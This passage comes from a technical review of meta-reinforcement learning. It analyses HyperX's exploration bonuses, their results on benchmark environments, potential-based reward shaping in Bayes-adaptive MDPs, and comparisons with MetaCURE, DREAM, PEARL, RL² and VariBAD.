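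2. Update the policy with PPO on the weighted sum of task reward and bonuses.
3. After each batch, also update $f$ to reduce its error on the hyper-states visited so far, leaving $g$ unchanged.
4. Lower $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ as training proceeds.

Task rewards and bonuses can differ greatly in size, so the implementation divides each by a running estimate of its standard deviation before adding them. In the published settings, $\lambda_e$ starts at 1 in every environment, while the starting value of $\lambda_h$ ranges from 0.1 to 10.

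Both bonuses should shrink on their own as hyper-states become familiar and predictions improve. HyperX still reduces their weights, so that the finished policy aims only at online return and does not keep seeking novelty in new tasks. By then, the bonuses may already have changed what the policy learned.

### Learning to climb the mountain

The HyperX paper compares four agents on Treasure Mountain, with ten training runs each: HyperX, VariBAD, RL² and the agent of Humplik and colleagues, which learns its belief from task labels. HyperX learned to climb the mountain and go straight to the treasure in all ten runs. The other agents all learned to walk round the circle. The label-trained agent's belief was trained on the true goal position, so its failure shows that supervising the belief does not by itself lead an agent to try a strategy that incurs a penalty.

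At first the HyperX agent walked along the circle without even stopping at the treasure. It then found the mountain top and stayed there, because its predictions were bad and the bonus was high. Its return fell during this time because it incurred the climbing penalty but could not yet use the information it gained. Once the networks had learned to handle the coordinates, the bonus faded and the agent began to walk from the top to the treasure.

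With the hyper-state bonus alone, the agent never learned to climb. The beliefs were meaningless early on, and the mountain top soon counted as explored, so the agent began to avoid it. Adding a bonus on states to VariBAD failed in the same way. The reconstruction-error bonus alone succeeded in seven of ten runs, so it accounts for most of HyperX's success on this task. All ten runs with both bonuses succeeded, but this is weaker evidence that adding the hyper-state bonus makes success more reliable. If the three failures had fallen at random among the twenty runs, all three would have been in the error-only group about 11% of the time.

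### The third goal in the middle room

The multi-stage gridworld tests the other bonus. It has three rooms of 3 by 3 cells in a row, joined by corridors three cells long. The agent starts in the centre of the middle room and has 50 steps. The first goal is in a corner of the middle room and gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on it. Reaching it unlocks a second goal in the outer room on the same side, which gives 10 per step. Reaching the second unlocks a third in another corner of the middle room, which gives 100 per step. All other steps give −0.1. Five steps on the third goal give more reward than an agent could collect in a whole episode by stopping at the second.

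The agent observes its position but not which goals are open, so its latent vector has to encode both where the goals are and what the agent has already done. The usual BAMDP does not cover this case, because the hidden state changes during the episode.

VariBAD found the first goal and stayed there. With an added exploration bonus on states, it found the second goal and stayed there. It had already visited every cell of the middle room many times while looking for the first goal, so the bonus gave it no reward for going back. HyperX found the third goal. Reaching the second goal changes its belief, and the middle room combined with the new belief gives novel hyper-states. Each agent had only three training runs, but the differences in where they stopped match what the bonuses would lead us to expect.

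### A cheetah with an exact belief

An agent can fail at a task like this because its belief is bad or because it never tries the right strategy. To separate the two causes, the researchers used an environment in which they could write down the exact belief. A simulated cheetah has to run either forwards or backwards, each with probability ½. In the usual version, the reward at each step is the cheetah's speed in the correct direction. In the sparse version, the cheetah gets this reward only when it is more than five units from the start. Closer in, it receives only a small penalty for its movements. It has 200 steps and no resets. The best strategy is to run past five units in one direction, check the reward and turn round if the direction is wrong, much like in the corridor.

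Six agents without bonuses scored between −1.1 and −0.1. They were VariBAD, RL², the label-trained agent and three agents designed to adapt over several episodes. The researchers let those three adapt halfway through the only episode. Scores this close to zero suggest that the agents learned to avoid the movement penalty by hardly moving.

The exact-belief agent receives the true probabilities of the two tasks as an input. These probabilities stay at ½ each until the agent sees a reward outside the interval, then become 0 and 1. Without a bonus, the agent never left the interval and scored −3.0, so perfect inference did not help it. A bonus on the belief alone did not help either (−3.6), presumably because the belief stays the same until the agent leaves the interval, so the bonus cannot favour one early action over another.

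The hyper-state bonus raised the exact-belief agent's score to 824. At the start of an episode, the bonus is highest far from the familiar starting position. When the cheetah crosses the boundary on the wrong side and its belief changes, the whole opposite side becomes novel. A bonus on states alone gave a score of 639. Agents trained that way often left the interval, found that the direction was wrong, and then went back in and stayed there, because they had already seen the opposite side in other episodes.

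The other combinations show how far the bonuses work with different agents:

| Agent | No bonus | Bonus on states | Hyper-state bonus | Hyper-state and error bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact belief | −3.0 | 639 | 824 | – |
| VariBAD | −1.1 | – | 462 | 819.6 (HyperX) |
| Belief trained on task labels | −0.1 | – | 840 | 850 |
| RL² | −0.7 | 463 | 477 | – |
| VariBAD with MetaCURE's bonus | −0.3 | 548 | 811 | – |

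For VariBAD, the hyper-state bonus alone gave a little over half of HyperX's score, and the reconstruction-error bonus alone gave −0.7. An agent that stays inside the interval sees the same kind of reward in both tasks, so its decoder makes little error and the error bonus is small. The label-trained agent did not need the error bonus, probably because labels make the belief easier to learn. MetaCURE's bonus, which rewards gaining information about the task, could replace the error bonus but not the hyper-state bonus. RL² has no decoder, so the error bonus could not be computed for it. With RL²'s hidden state used in place of the belief, the hyper-state bonus scored hardly higher than a bonus on states.

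Every agent that scored above 800 had the hyper-state bonus and some additional help with its belief. HyperX scored 819.6, very close to the 824 of the agent with exact beliefs, so having to learn the belief barely lowered the score here. Inference could hardly be easier, though, since there are only two tasks and a single reward is enough to distinguish them. The label-trained agent scored above 824, so that figure is not an upper limit.

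### A robot searching for a goal

Sparse AntGoal is a larger problem. The goal is somewhere within a radius of 3, and the four-legged robot has six episodes of 200 steps to find it. Within 1 of the goal, the reward rises as the robot gets closer. Everywhere else the robot loses 1 per step, in addition to penalties for movement and contact, so the best search is a spiral outwards from the start.

The researchers ran ten seeds per agent and counted an episode as a success if the robot entered the rewarded circle. RL² and the posterior-sampling agent PEARL learned to reach only goals close to the start. VariBAD sometimes searched in a spiral but missed the goal more often than HyperX, which had the highest success rate. Only agents that had explored well in the early episodes did well in the sixth. One published example shows HyperX searching in a clean spiral, but that run was hand-picked,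 and the paper describes the agent's search as only occasionally spiral-shaped. Training took 400 million steps, or roughly 65 hours on one graphics card.

### Pick-and-place with a robot arm

Meta-World is a benchmark of tasks for a simulated robot arm. In its pick-and-place task, the arm must lift an object and put it at a target, and both positions change from task to task. The agents trained on 50 such tasks to maximise their return over two episodes. The HyperX paper reports these success rates in new tasks:

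| Pick-and-place | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|
| Dense rewards: success rate | 29% | 43% |
| Dense rewards: runs that learned something | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Sparse rewards: success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Sparse rewards: runs that learned something | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

(The paper's text gives HyperX's dense success rate as 44.5%.) Training runs with dense rewards either learned the task almost perfectly or did not learn it at all, so the averages mainly reflect how many runs succeeded. The difference between six and nine successful runs is small. If the 15 successes were distributed at random between the two methods, HyperX would have nine or more of them about 26% of the time. The result is compatible with a benefit from the bonuses but is weak evidence for one.

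With sparse rewards, the arm receives 1 when it has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The bonuses did not help, although the researchers designed them for this kind of problem. They suspect that 150-step episodes leave too little time for exploration during meta-training. An arm moving at random also has to find, grasp and move the object before it receives its first reward, and neither bonus specifically encourages it to touch the object.

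### Benchmarks without room for improvement

On many standard benchmarks, VariBAD already explores well enough. In the dense version of AntGoal, it scored −123 in the first episode and HyperX scored −127. On sparse versions of two simpler Meta-World tasks, reaching for a point and pushing an object, both agents succeeded every time in the first episode, while MetaCURE's published success rates were 46% and 25% after ten episodes. How much a sparse reward hinders learning may therefore depend on the agent.

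Results were similar on PointRobot with rewards only within 0.2 of the goal. Episodes lasted 100 steps instead of the usual 20 to make interesting exploration possible. VariBAD and HyperX both adapted much faster than PEARL. The two differed slightly in final performance, but the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which was lower. In sample runs with goals at the end of the semicircle, HyperX searched more systematically, while VariBAD needed several attempts.

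HyperX's clear advantages therefore come from environments that the researchers built or made sparser themselves. These results do show that the failure exists and that the bonuses can remove it, but not how often a designer will encounter this failure.

The novelty measure also needed hand-picked features. On the two robot locomotion tasks, the networks $f$ and $g$ received only the parts of the state that matter for the search, which were the cheetah's position along the line or the ant's two coordinates. If they had received all the joint angles and velocities, the bonus could have rewarded unusual postures as much as new places. Choosing the right features requires knowing in advance that tasks differ by location or direction, knowledge that meta-training is supposed to make unnecessary.

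Some settings of the novelty networks also have a large effect. On the sparse cheetah task, the researchers varied them one at a time, with three runs each. Network depth and batch size mattered little. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced the score to 108, though rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 all worked. The score was more sensitive to the scale of the initial weights of $g$, which HyperX multiplies by 10. Factors of 1 and 15 gave scores of 597 and 533. The best frequency for updating $f$ depended on the environment.

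### HyperX in later comparisons

Other research groups have since used HyperX as a baseline, mostly with less favourable results. *MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) compares it with VariBAD and with a new agent that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on trajectories generated by that model. In the Rooms environments, the agent must find one goal in each of several consecutive rooms. In the Reacher environments, a two-link arm must find several hidden targets in the right order. The number in each environment's name gives the number of goals, and the table shows average returns over four training runs.

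| Environment | VariBAD | HyperX | MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot on a semicircle | 218.0 | 204.0 | 242.2 |
| Escape room | 70.7 | 66.9 | 73.9 |
| Rooms-3 | 158.7 | 111.8 | 156.2 |
| Rooms-4 | 88.1 | 14.1 | 136.7 |
| Rooms-5 | 0.9 | −15.8 | 113.1 |
| Reacher-1 | 473.7 | 505.9 | 655.5 |
| Reacher-2 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 285.8 |

HyperX had a lower average than VariBAD in eight of the study's ten environments, though several differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The Rooms results are the most surprising, because HyperX had solved a three-room gridworld in its own paper. In the new version, every goal except the last gives a reward only once. Rimon and colleagues also found that VariBAD's decoder predicted rewards next to the agent where there were none, so the agent stayed in places without a goal. HyperX uses the same kind of decoder, and extra exploration does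 not necessarily correct this error.

Tuning may explain part of the gap. On Reacher-1, Rimon and colleagues tried three sets of hyperparameters from the original papers. HyperX scored 505.9 with the best set and 14.3 with another, and it became unstable with the third. VariBAD was similarly sensitive, with scores of 473.7, 104.6 and 20.4, and HyperX's bonuses add more settings to tune.

Norman and Clune (2023) argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that HyperX addresses rare rewards but not exploration that requires sacrificing reward. In their account, exploring increases return only if the agent reliably uses what it finds. An untrained agent cannot do this, so exploring lowers its return and it learns to stop. A bonus can offset the loss for a while, but its weight falls to zero. If the agent has not learned to exploit its findings by then, the task reward again discourages exploration.

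The Dark Treasure Rooms environment is a grid with several hidden items, each worth a random amount between −4 and 2. The agent has ten episodes and can collect each item once per episode. A new item is worth −1 on average. It has a one-in-three chance of being positive, and a positive item is worth 1 on average each time the agent collects it. Trying a new item therefore raises the expected total reward only if the agent would return to a positive one in more than three later episodes.

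Norman and Clune's agent, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting, scored 2.0, compared with 0.2 for VariBAD and RL² and −0.2 for HyperX. HyperX moved more than VariBAD, but mostly to cells it had already visited, and it did not use what it found. In a maze where the agent sees where the rewards are but not whether they are good or bad, Norman and Clune's agent averaged 0.47, HyperX 0.07, and VariBAD and RL² 0. HyperX hardly moved in four of its five runs there.

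The new agent also has a different architecture and training method, so its lead does not measure the effect of the bonuses. Changing the rewards while keeping the same agents is a better test. When every item in the treasure rooms was worth between 0 and 2, VariBAD, RL² and HyperX all moved consistently and earned reasonable returns, which supports Norman and Clune's explanation. But HyperX can sometimes succeed even when exploration lowers the return. On Treasure Mountain, climbing lowers the return of an agent that cannot use the coordinates, and the bonuses kept the agent at the top until it learned to use them. The outcome seems to depend on whether the agent learns to use the information before the bonuses fade.

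In *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Qian (2025) compared HyperX with their agent SimBelief on six sparse-reward problems, with three runs each. SimBelief learns which tasks resemble each other, so that a success in one can help in similar ones. HyperX, VariBAD and RL² all had difficulty on the three robot-arm tasks, which were to reach a point, push an object and pick one up. Zhang and Qian attribute this to overreliance on the environment's reward. SimBelief also reuses old data to train its policy, whereas HyperX's PPO updates use only new data, so the belief may not account for all of the difference in performance.

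*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) used VariBAD but not HyperX as a baseline in mazes where only the goal gives a reward. Its agent has a larger memory that keeps a summary of every episode. In later episodes, the agent explored new parts of the maze and repeated fewer of its earlier paths.

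## What exploration bonuses do to the training objective

On average, the reward in a BAMDP equals the task reward. A bonus on hyper-states adds reward for the belief itself. When the agent in the corridor finds an end empty, it receives no task reward, but HyperX may still add a bonus because the combination of cell and belief is new. During meta-training, the policy therefore maximises a different objective, whose optimal policy need not be Bayes-optimal.

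A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't need an exploration bonus, because the value of the next hyper-state already accounts for how the agent can use what it learns. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. A neighbouring bush has a 0.1 probability of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Moving between the plants incurs a penalty of 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Staying on the weed has an expected return of 420. Trying the bush and returning if it is empty has an expected return of about 600, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar tries the bush.

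A policy that goes to the bush and stays there whatever it finds has a return of only 280. Until the learner has discovered how to turn back, going therefore lowers its return by 140, and training on reward alone discourages the trip. A bonus greater than 140 would keep the trip in the training data until the learner could benefit from it.

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem and analyses it in a small example, where one of $|A|$ actions reveals which action will be rewarded in the next episode and the others reveal nothing. A tabular version of RL² values the revealing action by the reward that follows it, which is small until the agent has learned to use that information. Until then, the agent takes the revealing action only about once in $|A|/\epsilon$ episodes, where $\epsilon$ is the share of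 random actions, so it gets few chances to learn. The paper proves that DREAM, which rewards the information directly, needs fewer samples by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

### When leaving the goal pays

The corridor with eight steps shows how a bonus can change the best policy. Suppose the agent receives a bonus $c$ whenever it reaches a hyper-state it has not yet visited in the current task. It walks to the right end and finds the goal there, with six steps left. Staying earns 1 per step. But the agent has never stood on the other four cells while knowing that the goal is on the right, so reaching each of them earns a bonus. If $c$ is above 1, the agent earns more by staying for two more steps and spending the last four walking to the far end.

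| After finding the goal | Task reward | New hyper-states | Total, $c = 0.5$ | Total, $c = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 7 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Stay for two steps, then walk away | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the right end is empty, the bonus does no harm, because the walk to the goal on the left passes through four new hyper-states anyway, and the agent earns its usual task reward of 3. So for $c$ between 1 and 2, the average task return of the best policy falls from 5 to 3. For $c$ below 1, the Bayes-optimal policy remains the best.

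A HyperX agent can collect the same novelty bonus at every step it remains in an unfamiliar hyper-state, because the novelty networks change only between batches. The reconstruction error can also stay high for many steps, as it did when the HyperX agent stopped on top of Treasure Mountain. With a penalty of 5.5 on the top and a reward of 10 at the treasure, staying on the top is better only if the weighted bonus there is more than 15.5 higher than at the treasure, in units of task reward. This distortion was useful at that stage of training but would be a serious fault in a finished policy.

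### What annealing guarantees

HyperX lowers the weights of its bonuses during training, a procedure known as annealing. Its effect on the best policy is easy to bound. Let $J(\pi)$ be the task return of policy $\pi$, $B(\pi)$ its total bonus and $\lambda$ the weight. If $\pi_\lambda$ maximises $J + \lambda B$ and $\pi^*$ is Bayes-optimal, then $J(\pi_\lambda) + \lambda B(\pi_\lambda) \geq J(\pi^*) + \lambda B(\pi^*)$, and therefore

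$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\lambda) \;\leq\; \lambda\,\big[B(\pi_\lambda) - B(\pi^*)\big] \;\leq\; \lambda\, H^+ r_{\max},$$

when each bonus lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. The possible loss shrinks in proportion to the weight. It can also disappear before the weight reaches zero, as it does in the corridor once $c$ falls below 1.

This bound applies to the best policy for the current objective, but PPO may not find that policy. Because PPO changes its policy in small steps, it can remain at a local optimum after the bonus is gone. The bonus weights may also fall before the agent has learned to use what it finds, as Norman and Clune warn.

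Without annealing, the bonuses may not fade completely, for two reasons. First, if a reward contains fresh random noise at every step, the decoder can reproduce it only if $m$ stores each random value, which the KL term discourages. The error, and so the bonus, then stays above its noise-free level. Second, the novelty bonus can return when the encoder changes, because a familiar situation then produces a belief that the novelty networks have not been trained on. The HyperX paper mentions a proposal by Yordanov (2019) to avoid this drift by summarising the history with a recurrent network with fixed random weights.

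### Bonuses that cancel out

Another approach is to design the bonus so that it leaves the best policy unchanged at any weight. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this for ordinary MDPs, and Lidayan and colleagues extend the method to BAMDPs. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that says how desirable each hyper-state is. The bonus for a step is the discounted potential of the new hyper-state minus the potential of the old one:

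$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s^+_{t+1}) - \Phi(s^+_t).$$

Writing $\Phi_t$ for $\Phi(s^+_t)$, the discounted sum over a whole task is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H^+-1} \gamma^t F_t = (\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\gamma^2\Phi_2 - \gamma\Phi_1) + \dots = \gamma^{H^+}\Phi_{H^+} - \Phi_0.$$

Every potential between $\Phi_0$ and $\Phi_{H^+}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent's actions cannot affect $\Phi_0$ but can affect $\Phi_{H^+}$, so the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the task. The bonus then shifts every policy's return by the same constant, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

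If the designer leaves the final potential in place, the policy that is best with the bonus can lose up to $2\gamma^{H^+}\Phi_{\max}$ in discounted task return, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the potential's largest absolute value. HyperX uses 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.97 on Treasure Mountain, which makes this bound about a tenth of $\Phi_{\max}$.

In the corridor, which has no discounting, the loss comes entirely from the final potential. A bonus of $c$ per new hyper-state is a potential difference, where $\Phi$ is $c$ times the number of hyper-states visited so far. This $\Phi$ depends on the history rather than on the current hyper-state alone, which the method allows. By the end, the agent that stayed has collected $2c$ in bonuses and the one that walked away $6c$. Setting the final potential to zero subtracts these amounts, so the two choices are again worth 7 and 3.

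A bonus that adds up to a constant can still speed up learning, because it gives the agent feedback earlier. Suppose $\Phi$ were the exact optimal value of each hyper-state for the number of steps left. The expected reward plus bonus would then be zero for the best action and negative for every other action. At the start of the corridor, the value is 5 with eight steps left. If the agent stays on cell 0, the value falls to 4 with seven steps left, so it receives −1 at once instead of losing a reward several steps later. Knowing these values exactly would make training unnecessary, but a rough estimate can also help.

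### Choosing a potential

To guide this choice, Lidayan and colleagues split the optimal value of a hyper-state into two parts:

$$V^*(s, h) = \underbrace{V^*(s, h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s, h) - V^*(s, h_0)}_{\text{information}},$$

where $h$ is the history and $h_0$ the empty history. The value of opportunity is what the agent could expect from its position if it had learned nothing. The value of information is the change due to what it has learned. Novelty bonuses and prediction-error bonuses stand in for information, and a reward for getting closer to a known goal stands in for opportunity.

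By this definition, bad news has a negative value. If the agent is on cell 2 with six steps left and has the prior belief of ½, its expected return is 4. The return rises to 6 if the agent knows that the goal is at cell 2 and falls to 3 if it knows that the goal is at the other end, so the information is worth 2 in the first case and −1 in the second, or ½ on average. Potentials that measure only how much the agent has learned cannot reproduce this difference between good and bad news, but they do not need to be exact to preserve the best policy.

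### The theorem and its missing condition

Lidayan and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that a bonus preserves the Bayes-optimal policy in every BAMDP if and only if it is a potential difference on the BAMDP's states, which they define as complete histories. The cancellation above proves the "if" direction. For the converse, they take a bonus that departs from the required form by $\Delta$ on one step and construct a problem where the true rewards of two actions differ by $\Delta/2$, so that the bonus reverses the agent's choice between them.

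The theorem's proof for endless tasks drops the final term, which is valid only if $\gamma^t\Phi_t$ goes to zero, a condition that the theorem's statement omits. Bounded potentials with $\gamma$ below 1 meet this condition. Without it, the theorem would cover every bonus, because each history has exactly one predecessor, so any bonus can be written as a potential difference with a $\Phi$ that tracks the bonuses collected so far. With the condition, the theorem means that a bonus is safe in every problem only if its discounted total is the same for every trajectory from the same start.

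HyperX's bonuses fail this test by design, because an agent collects more bonus if it visits unfamiliar hyper-states or places where the decoder predicts badly. The bonuses may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular problem, as a small $c$ does in the corridor, but this is not guaranteed while their weights are above zero.

The novelty bonus could be converted by using its weighted value as $\Phi$. The agent would then be rewarded for entering an unfamiliar hyper-state and penalized for returning to a familiar one. Staying in the same place would bring a penalty of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ per step. HyperX's novelty networks stay fixed during a batch, so the terms would still cancel. Converting the error bonus in the same way would leave the agent no lasting incentive to wait on the mountain top. Neither paper tests such a version of HyperX, so it is unknown whether the agent would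 still gather enough data there to train the decoder.

### Shaping in practice

Lidayan and colleagues tested their theorem on a recurrent agent that learns to play two slot machines, one paying with probability 0.1 and the other 0.9. Each task allowed ten pulls. Early in meta-training, the agent tried both machines too often, so they used a potential that counts the pulls of whichever machine paid first. Over ten training runs per setting, the agent learned faster with this potential than without it and still reached the optimal strategy. When they gave the agent the count directly as a bonus, it learned to stay with the first machine that paid, even if that was the worse one. This supports the theorem, but the potential here discouraged exploration, so the experiment does not show that shaping can solve HyperX's sparse-reward problems.

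A safe bonus can also fail to help learning. In Mountain Car, an ordinary single-task problem, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. With a direct bonus for distance from the bottom, the car learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the bonuses. Using the current distance as a potential removed this fault but did not help the car learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training did help. It does not penalise the car for rolling back to gain speed.

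### Rewarding information about the task

Many exploration methods reward information gain, the reduction in uncertainty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, apply this idea to the identity of the task. They train one network to predict the next reward and state from the history, and another to predict them from the true task, which is known during meta-training. The bonus is the first network's error minus the second's. If both predict perfectly, Bayes' rule gives

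$$\log \frac{p(r_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, M)}{p(r_{t+1}, s_{t+1} \mid \tau_{:t}, a_t)} = \log b_{t+1}(M) - \log b_t(M),$$

so the bonus is the increase in the log-probability that the belief assigns to the true task $M$. In the corridor, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the step that reveals the goal and zero on all others. In practice MetaCURE uses squared errors in place of log-probabilities, so the equation holds only approximately.

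Subtracting the second error keeps noise from inflating the bonus. Zhang and colleagues tested a navigation task with an added region where one of the agent's observations is random. Late in training, the network given the task still had an average error of 1.312 there, but the bonus averaged only −0.006. A bonus based on prediction error alone would have kept rewarding the agent for returning.

With a finite set of tasks, the total bonus is also limited. The bonuses in one task add up on average to the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the final belief, which cannot exceed the entropy of the prior however long the agent stays. This explains why VariBAD with MetaCURE's bonus alone failed on the sparse cheetah task. The HyperX paper notes that the bonus leads the cheetah only to the edge of the unrewarded interval. One reward beyond the edge reveals the task, so running to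 the other side earns no further bonus.

But a limited bonus can still change the best policy. In the corridor with a safe reward on the starting cell, searching in a single five-step episode earns 0.4 less on average than staying put. An information bonus with a weight above 0.58 adds more than 0.4 to the average return from searching, which makes searching the better policy. Since the bonus is a potential difference when $\gamma = 1$, resetting the final potential to zero would cancel its effect on the choice.

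MetaCURE limits the damage by training two policies. An exploration policy maximises the bonus plus a weighted task reward, and a separate exploitation policy learns from task reward alone. DREAM has the same division, but its exploration reward concerns the short code $z$ that it learns for each task:

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log q(z \mid \tau_{:t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_{:t})\big] - c,$$

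where $q$ is a network that infers the code from the history and $c$ is here a small cost per step. The logarithms cancel over an episode just as they do for MetaCURE. The difference lies in which information earns the reward. In the earlier example of the lamp and the two doors, a perfect version of MetaCURE's bonus pays $\ln 2$ for finding out either fact, while DREAM's exploration reward pays only for the door.

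The DREAM paper proves that, at its optimum, DREAM earns the same return in later episodes as an informed agent, provided the exploration episode is long enough and the agent can recover all the relevant information during it. In a gridworld where coloured buses lead to different places in each task, DREAM learned to read a map that shows their destinations, while VariBAD eventually earned only as much as an agent that does not explore.

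Separate exploration and exploitation policies suit evaluations that ignore rewards during the exploration episodes. To maximize online return, the agent must also decide whether information is worth the reward lost in gathering it. Neither exploration reward makes this comparison correctly, because DREAM's leaves out the task reward and MetaCURE's depends on the weight the designer gives the task reward.

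### Bonuses that fade as the agent learns

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse information-gain bonuses for an agent that learns the rules of a single environment. They prove that the bonus goes to zero as data accumulate if the agent's posterior concentrates on the true rules. Each policy's value with the bonus then converges to its value without it, so annealing is not needed in the limit. For smooth dynamics and a suitable Gaussian-process prior, their convergence bound shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ the number of input dimensions and $\alpha$ the smoothness. With $d = 4$ and $\alpha = 2$, the agent needs 16 times as much data to halve the bound.

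Their experiments use a version of Mountain Car with random disturbances. While the car acted at random, the estimated information gain fell towards zero, but the prediction error levelled off well above zero. The researchers then combined the information bonus with planning in a learned model. This agent solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs when the noise varied with the car's state, and in 17 of 20 when it was constant. With a bonus for unpredictable outcomes, it succeeded in 8 and 10 runs respectively. PPO never solved the task within 1,000 steps when either bonus was added to its rewards after the fact, as HyperX does with its own bonuses, so much of the gain depended on planning.

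Caron and colleagues' result does not apply directly to meta-training. Their agent stays in one environment and eventually has nothing more to learn, but a meta-trained agent returns to its prior at the start of every task and can gain the same information again. HyperX's hyper-state bonus can fade over meta-training because it depends on what the networks have been trained on across all tasks so far. A bonus for identifying the current task fades within each task and returns at the start of the next. In the corridor, the agent still receives $\ln 2$ for finding the goal in the millionth training task, so the designer has to anneal the bonus or cancel it at the end of each task.

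## Comparison with posterior sampling and with recurrent agents that keep no explicit belief

VariBAD's explicit belief requires a decoder, a second training objective and extra settings to tune. PEARL has no decoder, and its policy acts on one sampled task rather than on the whole belief. RL² and its successors have only a memory trained on reward. The explicit belief justifies these additions if the simpler agents get less reward in new tasks, or if a designer can use the belief for something a memory does not provide.

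### PEARL's single guess per episode

Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, designed PEARL mainly to reduce the amount of meta-training data. Researchers still use it often as a benchmark, according to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Its encoder turns each transition into a separate Gaussian over a latent vector $z$ and multiplies these Gaussians together. For one coordinate, the product has

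$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2},$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are the mean and variance for transition $n$. The order of the transitions makes no difference, which is correct for a task that stays fixed. But every transition narrows the result, so the encoder has to learn very wide Gaussians for uninformative ones. A hundred transitions with a variance of 100 each already bring the variance down to 1.

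PEARL trains its encoder to reduce the error of the critic, the network that estimates the return of each action. A KL penalty keeps the encoder's output close to a standard Gaussian. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder this way worked better than having it reconstruct states and rewards, which would be closer to VariBAD's method.

In a new task, PEARL draws $z$ from the prior and keeps it for a whole episode. It then draws again from the posterior given the transitions it has collected. Suppose a robot has to run either left or right, and its reward at each step is its speed in the correct direction. If PEARL draws the wrong direction, it loses about as much in the first episode as it would have gained with the right one, so its average return in that episode is about zero. The first reward reveals the correct direction, but in a 200-step episode PEARL doesn't act on it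 until the episode ends 199 steps later.

An exact posterior sampler would make the simulated cheetah run the right way from the second episode on. Zintgraf and colleagues show example runs in which PEARL's cheetah may still go the wrong way in the second episode. This suggests that PEARL's learned distribution over tasks is inaccurate, which adds to the loss from committing to one sample.

Sampling a task is still much better than ignoring uncertainty. When Rakelly and colleagues replaced the distribution over $z$ with a single value, their agent could not solve a navigation task with sparse rewards. Its exploration then came only from random noise in its actions, which did not carry it consistently towards one place.

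### Searching a semicircle

That navigation task is the PointRobot search for a goal on a semicircle of radius 1. In the harder version, the agent gets a reward only within 0.2 of the goal, so standing at one point on the arc checks about an eighth of it. An agent that checks a new eighth in each episode needs 4.5 episodes on average to find the goal, close to the average of five that PEARL needed before it began to adapt. Rakelly and colleagues gave PEARL dense rewards during meta-training because learning from sparse ones was too hard.

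A Bayes-optimal agent would walk along the arc of possible goal positions, checking new ones as it goes. Zintgraf and colleagues trained VariBAD and RL² for three episodes per task, then ran both, along with PEARL, for 30 episodes. VariBAD adapted much faster than PEARL. In an example with the goal at the far end of the arc, VariBAD searched several places within one episode, while PEARL tested one place per episode. Both agents returned to the goal quickly once they had found it. RL² also adapted fast, but its returns were less stable over the 30 episodes.

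### First-episode returns in locomotion

The 2021 VariBAD paper compares the agents on six locomotion settings, with ten training runs each. In three, an ant-like robot, a cheetah or a humanoid must run forwards or backwards. In the others, the cheetah must match an unknown speed, the ant must reach an unknown position, and a two-legged walker must cope with unknown physical properties.

Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did not perform well until the third. VariBAD achieved higher returns than RL² in five settings and about the same in the cheetah's speed task. In several settings, VariBAD's returns came close to the informed agent's.

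The PEARL paper ranks the agents differently. It counts only returns after two episodes of adaptation, and by this measure PEARL matched or exceeded RL² on all six of the paper's locomotion tasks. PEARL also needed 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier methods, because it trains its policy on old data as well as new. VariBAD uses PPO, which requires fresh data, and this gives PEARL an advantage in data efficiency that is unrelated to how either agent handles uncertainty. However, when return is counted from the first step, posterior sampling loses some return that more training data cannot recover.

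The comparison with RL² is harder to interpret because RL² can also adapt within an episode, so it does not share PEARL's main weakness. Zintgraf and colleagues found that RL² learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD, and they suspect the cause is sending the reward gradient through a recurrent network. If so, the decoder may help mainly by making the recurrent network easier to train, rather than by giving the policy an explicit measure of uncertainty.

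### Reaching and pushing with a robot arm

VariBAD's largest published lead comes from Meta-World's reaching and pushing tasks. In 2021, Zintgraf and colleagues reported these success rates, with results for MAML, a method that adapts by gradient steps in the new task:

| Agent | Episode scored | Reach | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10 | 48% | 74% |
| PEARL | 10 | 38% | 71% |
| RL² | 10 | 45% | 87% |
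| VariBAD | 1 | 100% | 100% |

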